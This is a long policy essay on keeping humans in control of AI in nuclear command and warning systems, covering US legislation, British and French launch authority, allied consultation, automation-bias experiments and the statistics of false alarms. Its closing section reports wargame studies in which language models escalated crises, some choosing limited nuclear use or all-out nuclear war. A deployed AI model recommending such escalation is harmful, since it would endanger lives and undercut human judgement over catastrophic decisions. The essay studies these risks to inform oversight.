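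The negotiations over Iran show how an administration can get around a spending ban. Senate Democrats want to cut off funding for offensive operations but still let American forces defend themselves. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Jewish Insider (*Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope*, 2026) that the proposal was "a fiction", because the administration classifies everything it does against Iran as defensive. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, thought the wording "pretty carefully drafted". Both may be right, since careful wording does little to restrain an administration if it decides what the words mean. A ban on letting AI make launch decisions has the same weakness, because the Pentagon could classify almost any system as decision support.

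Senators can also seek commitments from nominees. The President needs the Senate's consent to appoint a head of STRATCOM, and nominees answer long written questions beforehand. Correll's answers in 2025 are among the most detailed public evidence of what the command wants from new technology. A senator could ask the next nominee to promise that no model will send an attack warning to the President unchecked, and later hold them to it. From January, Democrats will also be able to reject nominees. Anticipating this, Republicans moved in early December to consider more than 100 nominees together before losing the Senate. A president can also leave a post to an acting official for a time, as Trump has with the Navy.

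Audits are slower. The GAO's work on NORAD took years to have an effect and never achieved its main aim, but it gave Congress facts that officers had not volunteered. Auditors could now check whether warning officers review a model's output and how often they disagree with it. But Congress does not consistently favour more auditing. The Senate draft would repeal a requirement for the GAO to review missile defence programmes, which are among the first in which machines may have to act faster than people can.

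### What members are allowed to know

All of this depends on Congress finding out what the Pentagon has built. Members of the defence committees can get classified briefings, but few of their staff have the clearances to follow up, and fewer still could evaluate a neural network. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can limit the normal reporting to the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees. Those members cannot easily ask an outside expert whether what they have heard makes sense.

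Members alarmed by a briefing also have trouble telling voters. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record. But a member who revealed secrets about nuclear command this way would probably lose access to classified information and could face expulsion. Such a disclosure would also be wrong in most cases, because details of a warning system could help an enemy fool it.

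Congress could partly remedy this by requiring a public version of every report, with the technical details in a secret annex. The public version could give the number of AI systems in NC3, the tasks they perform, the rank of the person who approves their output, and the number of serious incidents in the past year. This would give voters far more information than they have today while revealing little to an enemy.

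### Presidents and judges

Presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot interfere with how they command the armed forces, often in statements they issue when signing defence laws. The strength of the claim depends on the subject. Congress has express powers to fund the forces and to make rules for governing them, and deciding what equipment they may buy falls well within both powers. A ban on machines deciding to launch also preserves the President's authority over that decision, so it is about the least intrusive rule that Congress could make.

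Congress could constrain a president more effectively with a prohibition than with another statement of policy like Section 1638. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and later courts have often followed his reasoning. A president who installed an automatic launch system despite a clear ban would be in that weak position. With only Section 1638 in place, his lawyers could argue that Congress had offered advice and that he had considered it.

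Someone with standing would still have to bring the case. American courts require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury of their own that the court can remedy, and an unlawful launch system injures no particular person until it fires. Secrecy makes standing even harder to establish. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to let a taxpayer sue to find out how the CIA spent its money. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls, because they could not show that it was. A citizen who suspected that STRATCOM had removed a person from the warning system would have the same problem. Clifford Johnson's lawsuits over launch on warning failed for other reasons, but he would struggle to establish standing today.

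Soldiers and legislators have had little more success in court. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed, partly for lack of standing, a suit by an army captain who believed that the war against Islamic State was illegal. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over a law that weakens Congress's power.

A whole chamber may be able to sue. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington let the House sue over money that Trump had spent on a border wall after Congress refused to provide it. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling because the dispute had ended, so it binds nobody, but another court could still adopt its reasoning. That reasoning depended on the House's power over spending, so a House under Democratic control could try the same argument against a launch system that broke a spending ban. It could hardly use the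 argument to enforce Section 1638, which does not mention money. The chance to make that argument is probably the most important practical thing that negotiators gave up in 2024.

A clear ban would also help people inside the Pentagon, who are likely to know about a violation long before any court does. An engineer who refused to connect a prohibited system, or an officer facing a court martial for disobedience, could cite the ban, but could not safely rely on a provision worded with "should".

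### Restricting the President instead

Some members of Congress think the President's power to launch nuclear weapons is a greater danger than AI. Markey and Lieu, who sponsored the AI bill, have also been introducing the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act since 2016. It would forbid the President to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike. A simpler bill, which Adam Smith proposed in 2017 and later with Senator Elizabeth Warren, would make it US policy not to use nuclear weapons first. Neither bill has become law. Like Section 1638, Smith's bill states a policy but provides no means of enforcing it.

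Supporters of these bills argue that the Constitution requires Congress to consent to starting a war, and that a nuclear war is the clearest case. Opponents reply that allies in Europe and Asia rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack is about to overwhelm them. If carrying out that threat required a vote in Congress, enemies might stop believing it, and some allies might want nuclear weapons of their own. The constitutional objection is also more serious here than for AI, because these bills would take a choice away from the President in wartime.

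A first-use law would do little about faulty software. Under the 2017 version of Markey and Lieu's bill, a strike counted as first use only if the President had not determined that the enemy had launched a nuclear attack. A president who believed a false warning could sincerely make that determination and lawfully fire. Conversely, the AI ban would not restrain a president who ordered a surprise attack without consulting a computer. Even if Congress passed both laws, a president who trusted a mistaken model could start a nuclear war without breaking either.

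To reduce that risk, Congress would have to address the warning itself or the vulnerable silo-based missiles that pressure a president to decide quickly. The Senate committee's draft would work against the second option. It would forbid AI to decide on a launch, but it would also forbid the Pentagon to reduce the number of intercontinental ballistic missiles.

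## How do Britain, France and other allies assign responsibility?

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines rather than in silos that an attack could destroy. The submarine on patrol is very hard to find, so a prime minister who hears of an attack can wait to see whether it is real. The missiles normally need several days' notice to fire and have had no targets set since 1994, according to Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, an account of British nuclear command by a retired rear admiral who used to be in charge of policy on it. Software that saves a minute or two is therefore worth much less to Britain than to the United States. If Britain turns out to be cautious about AI, its reliance on submarines may explain more of that caution than democratic accountability does.

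### The Prime Minister and the letters

Only the Prime Minister can order a British launch. The defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs that this holds even when the weapons are part of a wider NATO response (Westminster Brief, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). In a crisis the Prime Minister may name deputies, who would decide if the Prime Minister died. A small group of ministers and officials advises the Prime Minister. Gower writes that the armed forces have no formal role in the advice or the decision, except to explain whether an option would work, and that no other nuclear state has this arrangement. The rules are in the secret Prime Minister's Nuclear Directive and other documents that follow from it. Gower doubts that the public will ever see any of them.

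This makes political responsibility very clear, but it leaves a British admiral who has legal doubts with no formal channel for raising them. The head of STRATCOM, by contrast, can refuse an unlawful order, according to Robert Kehler.

Every new prime minister also writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine. Andy Burnham faced this task when he took office in July 2026, and Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes what it involves. A captain would open the letter only if a nuclear attack on Britain had killed both the Prime Minister and the deputy. No government has published one, but scholars think that a prime minister has four main choices:

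1. retaliate;
2. do not retaliate;
3. contact an allied command, such as the American one, and follow its instructions;
4. let the captain decide.

Accounts differ on who briefs the Prime Minister. According to Gower, Cabinet Office staff explain the options. Il Post reports that the Chief of the Defence Staff arrives with admirals, draft letters and a shredder for spoiled copies. Both groups could attend, but if officers supply the drafts, they have more influence than Gower's description of their formal role suggests. The Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* asks what legal advice prime ministers receive at this point. The government has not explained this.

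The letters show that a leader can be clearly responsible for a decision but hardly accountable for it. Each letter has one known author, whom voters or MPs put in office. But officials destroy it unread when the author leaves office, so nobody can judge what it said. If a captain does open it, the author is already dead.

Britain's letters of last resort also resemble Lowther and McGiffin's automatic system, since a leader chooses the response long before the attack. The important difference is that a submarine captain must first establish that the country has been destroyed. Gower describes a long process with many stages, the details of which are secret. AI could plausibly help, for example by searching weak radio signals for signs of life in Britain, but relying on it would be unwise. A submarine on patrol almost never transmits, because that could reveal its position, so the captain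 could not ask anyone ashore whether the software was right.

### Two officers and no code

If the Prime Minister is alive and orders a launch, the message goes out from one of several protected sites in and around London, the main one deep under the Ministry of Defence. Once the Prime Minister has given the order, two authorised people handle the message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers authenticate and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. The captain may not be one of them. The captain then takes the submarine to a safe firing position and waits for the ordered time. At launch, the captain turns a key and the weapon engineer officer squeezes a trigger.

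British missiles have no permissive action links, which are locks that require a code to open. They cannot have them, because a captain acting on the prime minister's letter of last resort would have nobody left to send the code. Each submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch, and the protection against a rogue crew is the number of people who would have to take part. If Britain replaced one of the two authenticating officers with software, it would lose more protection than the United States would, because it has no such locks as a further safeguard.

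British procedure also discourages haste. Gower says that because nobody can recall a missile, officials would invariably advise a prime minister with any doubt to withhold the order until the last safe moment, rather than send it and hope to cancel it later. An independent unit inside the ministry analyses every patrol and has records going back to 1968. If Britain ever puts AI into this system, that unit would be well placed to record how the AI performs, but its findings are secret too.

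### What the Lords asked for

In December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee's summary of its report, warns that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make accidental or deliberate escalation more likely. An enemy might hack a tool or corrupt its training data, and people might mistake statistical correlations in its outputs for facts. One of the committee's expert witnesses added that AI had to be considered alongside cyber and space technologies, which have created new weaknesses in nuclear command.

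No American bill goes nearly so far. The Senate committee's ban covers the decision to launch, whereas the Lords committee's would also cover warning, analysis and communications, and probably software that detects intruders on a network. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords committee, accepted when opening a debate on its report that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence and protect nuclear command from cyberattack (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). He still wanted a prohibition because the worst outcome was so bad.

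The Ministry of Defence replied to this recommendation in February 2024, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It repeated the 2022 promise of human political control and added that Britain is encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same. It neither accepted the prohibition nor gave a reason for refusing it. The ministry did explain why it refused a different recommendation, to define autonomous weapons. It was concerned that campaigners might use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It may have had the same worry about nuclear command, but it didn't say so.

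Lisvane told the Lords that ministers had accepted human control but had not committed to removing AI entirely. Some members of his committee did not want more restraint. Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, agreed that people must stay in control of nuclear weapons but feared falling behind enemies in everything else. Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who told the House that he advised three companies interested in defence AI, urged the minister not to let undue caution delay progress.

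A complete ban was probably too broad, but the government could have defended a narrower position. It could have listed the tasks for which it would never use AI, or promised that a person would check any warning before it reached the Prime Minister. Instead, ministers have kept repeating the same sentence. In February 2025 a peer asked who was working on putting AI into nuclear command and whether anyone had commissioned research on the risks. Coaker (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*, replied for the government that it does not discuss such matters in detail, though research on the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. In March 2026 an MP asked about safeguards for AI in the submarine force. Pollard (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, gave nearly the same answer, and the research was still under way, but neither minister said who was doing it.

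### A committee that reports to the Prime Minister

Wired-Gov's *Drift at the MoD* reports that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, believes secrecy has kept Parliament from properly scrutinising the cost of Britain's nuclear programmes. These programmes cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18% of the defence budget, and their share may reach a quarter. *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026), by British Pugwash, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives examples of this secrecy. The Ministry of Defence has withheld the dates on which it expects important upgrades to enter service. It had sent Parliament a progress report every year since 2011, but published none for 2023 or 2024.

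In June 2026 the UK government agreed to set up a special committee of MPs to examine nuclear spending and programmes. According to its letter to the Lords' defence committee (UK Government, 2026), the Prime Minister will appoint the members, who will meet only in private. They will publish only an annual summary of their work, which the government must agree. Their findings will go only to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. In a second letter, Jarvis and Campbell (2026) explained that the committee is not meant to have powers to share information with other committees, though it may appoint specialist advisers. An answer that Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens* dates to 20 October 2026 still describes the committee in the future tense.

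This would improve auditing. MPs with clearances could ask whether a warning upgrade contains machine learning, and an adviser who understood neural networks could help them judge the reply. The National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to the GAO, could send the committee its secret work. But on these terms the committee would report its findings to the Prime Minister, whose decisions it was examining. If it discovered that software was sending unchecked warnings to Downing Street and the Prime Minister did nothing, it would have no obvious way to tell the Commons. American committees have many weaknesses of their own, but their members are not chosen by the President.

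Ministers are also replaced more often than weapons. John Healey signed the first letter as Defence Secretary on 5 June, and Dan Jarvis signed the second on 25 June. Later in the year, Antena 3's *Trei dintre cele patru submarine britanice care asigură descurajarea nucleară* quoted a third Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting. None of the three is likely to be in office when a model approved in 2026 makes its first serious error.

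### The French President

In France, the authority to order a nuclear launch belongs to the President, who is directly elected and heads the armed forces under the Constitution. The Defence Code, whose rules on this date back to a 1964 decree, makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for having the order carried out. The President uses a personal code to prove that the order is genuine. On a missile submarine, the captain and the second-in-command reportedly must each authenticate it. France also has a system called governmental control, which must guarantee that the President can always order a launch and that nobody can launch without that order. A special unit of the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, does part of this work, so some of the people guarding against misuse are outside the units that would fire.

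The British and French leaders have similar power over the weapons but answer to different people.

| | British Prime Minister | French President |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove them | A majority of the House of Commons, or their own party | Parliament sitting as a High Court, by two thirds, for a grave breach of duty |
| Whether national courts can try them for official acts | Yes in principle, but a war crimes charge needs the Attorney General's consent | No |
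| Whether the International Criminal Court can try them | Yes in principle | Yes in principle |
| Who decides if they are killed | Deputies named in advance, then the letter | The president of the Senate becomes acting president; the nuclear arrangements are secret |

Britain and France have joined the International Criminal Court, so a leader who survived a wrongful launch would face at least one court that an American president does not. The risk of prosecution there is modest, however. When France ratified the court's statute, it declared that the provisions on war crimes concern only conventional weapons. British and French courts, like American ones, have been reluctant to review nuclear policy in advance. In 1962 Britain's highest court refused to let protesters who had tried to block a bomber base argue at their trial that nuclear weapons harmed the country's interests. In 1995 the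 Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to review President Chirac's decision to resume nuclear tests because it considered the decision an act of government.

France has gone further than Britain in making ethical advice on military technology public. Its Defence Ministry set up an ethics committee of civilian and military members in 2020, and in 2021 the committee published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. The committee wanted France to renounce fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules for using force without any human judgement, partly because they would break the chain of command. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders understood them, set their limits and stayed responsible for them.

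A machine that launched nuclear missiles by itself would clearly fail the committee's test. But a model that summarises warning data for the President is not a weapon, and the opinion offers little guidance on it. The committee also only advises the minister. Britain's nearest equivalent, the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, is weaker still. A senior ministry official chairs it, and by the end of 2023 it had met six times without publishing its minutes, though the ministry promised to publish them. Extending either body's work to nuclear warning would be an easy reform if its members had the necessary security clearances.

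France has said little publicly about AI and nuclear deterrence. In February 2025, at its AI summit in Paris, it sponsored a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. The three-power promise of 2022, which France repeated in 2026, applies more directly to nuclear command.

In March 2026 President Macron invited European partners to take part in French nuclear exercises but kept the decision to fire for the French President alone. Britain and France had agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025. UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* quotes the British government's assurance that each country will still decide independently. Antena 3 reports that the two countries' air forces have since held their first joint exercise simulating a nuclear strike, with British Typhoons and French Rafales. The Typhoons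 carry no nuclear weapons, so they presumably flew in support.

British and French leaders need independent information to make independent decisions. If both came to rely on the same AI-assisted assessment of a crisis, a single error could mislead them both, even though each believed they were deciding independently.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

Allied defence ministers discuss nuclear policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966. Every member of the alliance except France takes part, as Večernji list's *Velikoj Britaniji se trese tlo pod nogama u NATO-u* notes. The group works by consensus. NATO says a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit approval as well as authorisation from the US President and the British Prime Minister. This requirement applies only to missions under NATO's name, so it does not give every member a general veto over nuclear use. No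 treaty takes away the President's power to use American weapons on his own authority, and the allies' 1962 guidelines provided for consultation only if time and circumstances allowed.

Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, the United States keeps bombs at bases in Europe, and Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supply aircraft and pilots that could deliver them. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime, and only the US President can release them. Britain is buying 12 F-35A aircraft for the same role. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told the House of Lords that a mission would require American approval to use the bombs, the agreement of the Nuclear Planning Group, and the Prime Minister's authorisation to use British aircraft.

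An ally in this arrangement can therefore refuse to take part by keeping its pilots on the ground, and Washington could not easily replace them during a crisis. But the ally cannot stop the President from hitting the same target with a missile from an American submarine. Britain has more control over its own weapons. NATO's council can ask for a British launch, but Gower is clear that the Prime Minister may refuse.

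Legislators have occasionally made nuclear sharing safer. In late 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft on alert, loaded with American bombs. In at least one case, a single young American sentry was the main obstacle to unauthorised use. Their alarm helped to persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for those weapons in 1962. Parliaments in the host countries, unlike Congress, have struggled even to confirm that the bombs are there. When Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2013 that American bombs were stored at the Volkel air base, the Dutch government would not confirm it.

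Allies can learn even less about AI in American warning systems. NATO's review board for data and AI is developing a certification standard for responsible use, according to the Ministry of Defence. The standard could help with software that the alliance buys for itself, but it doesn't cover the models that NORAD or STRATCOM use. No published agreement gives an ally the right to test those models or see their error rates. Ministers can ask about them in the planning group, but the Americans decide what to answer.

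Britain is slightly better placed to check American warnings because the Royal Air Force operates one of the five warning radars, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire. It can compare that radar's data with what the Americans report, but the satellites are American, so it can check only the radar evidence for itself. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee drew attention to the scale of Britain's dependence on the United States in nuclear matters and intelligence, according to Wired-Gov's *MPs and Lords call for more clarity on Government’s plan*. France and Germany announced plans in 2025 for their own early-warning system. The usual argument for such a system is that Europe should rely less on Washington, but it would also give Europeans their own data to test an American model against.

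### South Korea and Japan

The United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991 and keeps none in Japan. Neither country supplies aircraft to carry them, so both rely on talks with the United States and lack the power that Belgium and the Netherlands have to refuse to carry out a nuclear strike.

South Korea has the more developed arrangement. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, President Biden promised President Yoon Suk-yeol to make every effort to consult Seoul about any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The two governments created a Nuclear Consultative Group, and in 2024 they signed guidelines on how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation. Seoul could presumably withhold that support, which gives it some of the leverage that European hosts have, but the US President still decides whether to use the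 weapons.

Japan has discussed these subjects with American officials in a regular dialogue since 2010, and the two governments agreed their own guidelines in December 2024 but have not published them. Japanese governments find it particularly hard to be open about the subject because Japan suffered the only nuclear attacks and its official principles rule out possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. A minister who questioned Washington closely about launch procedures would have to acknowledge at home how much Japan depends on American nuclear weapons.

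Since December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea have shared missile warning data in real time. Japan and South Korea have good radars of their own and can often detect a North Korean missile once it is in the air. They depend much more on American satellites and analysts for signs that a launch is coming. Both countries endorsed the statement on human control of nuclear decisions at the 2024 Seoul summit, but nothing published suggests that either can inspect American warning software.

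### A warning that Seoul cannot check

Suppose relations with North Korea are at their worst in decades. An American AI model combines satellite images with intercepted messages and produces a report that North Korea is preparing a nuclear strike. An American officer approves the report, and Washington shares the conclusion with Seoul and Tokyo, but not the model or most of the data. North Korea has not launched a missile, so the allies' radars have nothing to detect. Officials in both capitals find the report convincing, put their own forces on alert and tell Washington they agree.

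The President now has what looks like three governments reaching the same judgement. With the invented crisis figures from the earlier false alarm (99% of real cases caught, a false alarm on one day in 10,000, a one in 1,000 chance of attack that day), the report is about 91% likely to be right. If an adviser mistook Seoul's agreement for a second, independent detection of the same quality, the figure would appear to be

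1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (1 ÷ 999) × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001)²) ≈ 99.999%

The true figure is still 91%, because Seoul has only repeated the model output that Washington already had. Consultation would have made everyone more certain without adding any evidence. It could also make a mistake harder to stop, because North Korea would see South Korean and Japanese forces going on alert and might prepare to fire in earnest.

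Consultation could also work well in this case, because no missile is in flight and allies have hours to ask questions. South Korean analysts know the North better than most Americans do, and one of them might recognise the movements as an annual exercise. But they could check the American conclusion only if Washington shared the images, or at least disclosed that the conclusion came from a model and which evidence the model used.

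South Korea has some power to hold Washington to account. It could refuse to let its forces support a strike, and afterwards it could end the arrangement or send American troops home. But its government could hardly judge Washington's explanation if it never saw how the warning came about. South Korea's National Assembly and Constitutional Court can hold the country's own leaders to account, but neither can summon the officer who approved an American warning. The Assembly impeached Yoon, who had signed the Washington Declaration, for declaring martial law, and the Court upheld the decision in April 2025, removing him from office.

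Allies mostly add consultation. They add accountability only when Washington needs something from them, such as a pilot or a base, and they know enough to withhold it for a good reason. Few allies meet both conditions. The planning group and the two Asian forums could improve accountability without access to any code by asking Washington to label every warning that relies on a model, give the rank of the person who approved it, and disclose whether two apparently separate confirmations come from the same data. Agreeing would serve the United States' own interests, because an ally that distrusts a warning may keep its aircraft on the ground when the warning is true.

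## Does a person in the loop actually exercise judgement?

A warning officer who approved every conclusion a model produced would satisfy the wording of most official promises but would not stop any false alarms. Keeping a person in the loop is useful only if that person sometimes overrules the model, and does so more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret "vast data streams". His predecessor had spoken only of tools in development. It is unclear from the quotation whether the data include missile warnings. Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, fears that faster processing will weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as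 well as of launch decisions.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert, as a warning officer would by confirming a false report of an attack. An error of omission is overlooking something because the system raised no alert, such as a real attack that the model had filtered out. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

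Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. The automated tracking and identification had failed, and the crews routinely relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and trusted their own mistaken judgement. Telling officers to be more sceptical of computers would therefore prevent some disasters and cause others.

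### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

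After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten real rounds. They had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, then gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

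Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had been extensively tested. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI.

The most useful result is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

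However, some of the advice was right, so people who switched their answers may have been sensible rather than biased. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The main figures therefore measure how easily people change their minds more than how often a machine misleads them.

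A later comparison comes closer to measuring bias. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, civilians switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of all trials and cadets in 3.9%, including trials where the AI was right in the total. In trials with wrong advice alone, the predicted rates were about 18% for civilians and 8% for cadets, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

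This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians, and were already much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice compared with the civilians' 52%. They were also students who had not yet served as officers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure may be misleading. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals (1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets) almost exactly match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (about 1,580 and 519, based on the proportions they report). If they counted all those rounds, many of the people recorded as rejecting good advice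 had kept an answer that the AI agreed with. The comparison on wrong advice is more reliable, because only people who changed their answer could count as misled.

These conditions are very different from those of nuclear command. The participants worked alone, with nothing at stake, and could see the aircraft. A president would see only the sensor data as interpreted by staff and their software. An officer who overrules a model does so in front of superiors who may already believe it. Participants also had to answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less likely to defer to it, whereas a warning screen normally shows its conclusion first.

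The advice in these experiments was often wrong, whereas a model on a warning network would be right nearly every day for years. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In this respect, the experiments probably make people look more alert than they would be on a quiet night shift. However, warning officers know that nearly every alert in history has been false, which gives them a reason for doubt that survey participants lacked.

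### The alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of an officer doubting a nuclear warning comes from the Soviet Union. On 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker outside Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Relations with Washington were very bad after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

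Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He thought a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He distrusted the satellite system, which had only recently entered service, and the ground radars had not confirmed any launches. The usual explanation for the error is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that caused the satellites to report launches.

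Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data, such as what an attack would be meant to achieve and how thoroughly the engineers had tested the equipment. Governments presumably hope for this kind of judgement when they promise to keep a person in the loop.

But it would be unwise to base a policy on Petrov's example. Most of the detail comes from his memory, and he did not tell the story publicly until the 1990s. He admitted that he had never been certain. His strongest reason for doubting the alarm was that a real attack would not begin with only a handful of missiles, but a small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might well have begun that way. The false alarm of 1979 showed a full-scale attack, so it would have given him no such reason for doubt.

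Petrov's case shows that a person can overrule a computer under enormous pressure, but not how often other officers would have done the same. Petrov thought that his civilian education had helped, and that colleagues with purely military training might have passed on the warning as real. Officers in his post had no authority to launch anything, and their superiors might still have rejected the warning because the radars would have detected no missiles. The case also does not show how Petrov would have treated a system that had been right every day for ten years.

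### How much should one alarm count?

Petrov's doubt was good statistics as well as good luck. In the earlier example of a false alarm, a warning from a very accurate model had only about a 1% chance of being genuine on an ordinary day, because real attacks are so rare. The same invented figures can show what a second sensor adds. The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

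If a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. The first alarm raises the odds from 0.000001 to about 0.0099, or roughly 1%, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose that a second sensor of the same quality, working on a different physical principle, also reports an attack. If its errors have nothing to do with the first sensor's, the odds rise by another factor of 9,900:

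0.0099 × 9,900 ≈ 98

The odds are now 98 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 99%. This is why dual phenomenology is a strong safeguard.

The second step holds only if the sensors' false alarms are independent, so that on a day when the first sensor raises one, the second still has only a one-in-10,000 chance of doing the same. A single AI model that processes both feeds can easily break this condition. If it learnt what an attack looks like from a single simulator, it may apply the same mistaken idea to both feeds. It may also use one feed to interpret the other. If the satellite seems to show a launch, the model may reasonably treat a faint smudge on the radar as a missile when it would otherwise have dismissed it as noise. The officer then sees a satellite warning and a radar confirmation that exists only because of that warning.

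The table shows how quickly the value of agreement falls as the errors become linked.

| When one feed gives a false alarm, how often the other does too | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 99% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 time in 100 | 50% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9% |
| Always | 1% |

This matters even if the model rarely fails. If only one false alarm in a hundred spreads from one feed to the other, an alarm on which both sensors agree is no more likely to be real than false. The officer could not tell which row of the table applied, because the screen would look the same in all of them.

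The same arithmetic can measure what the officer contributes. An officer who approves every alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by one, so the chance of an attack after a single alarm stays at 1%. If the officer instead approves nearly all real alarms but rejects nine out of ten false ones, their approval multiplies the odds by about ten and raises the chance to 9%. This second officer is exercising judgement and will stop most false alarms, but their approval alone is still far from enough to justify a launch. An officer who relies only on the model's summary will also tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

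### Crises played by language models

Leaders receive more than warnings. A language model might also draft an assessment of the enemy's intentions or suggest responses, and researchers have tested what such models recommend in simulated crises.

The early studies used models that companies have since replaced. In wargames between fictional countries, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with details of the scenario.

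In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) played three newer models against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model publicly signalled what it would do, then privately chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Simulated accidents sometimes made a nuclear move more escalatory than the model had chosen.

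| Model (14 appearances each) | Reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher | Reached a threat against cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

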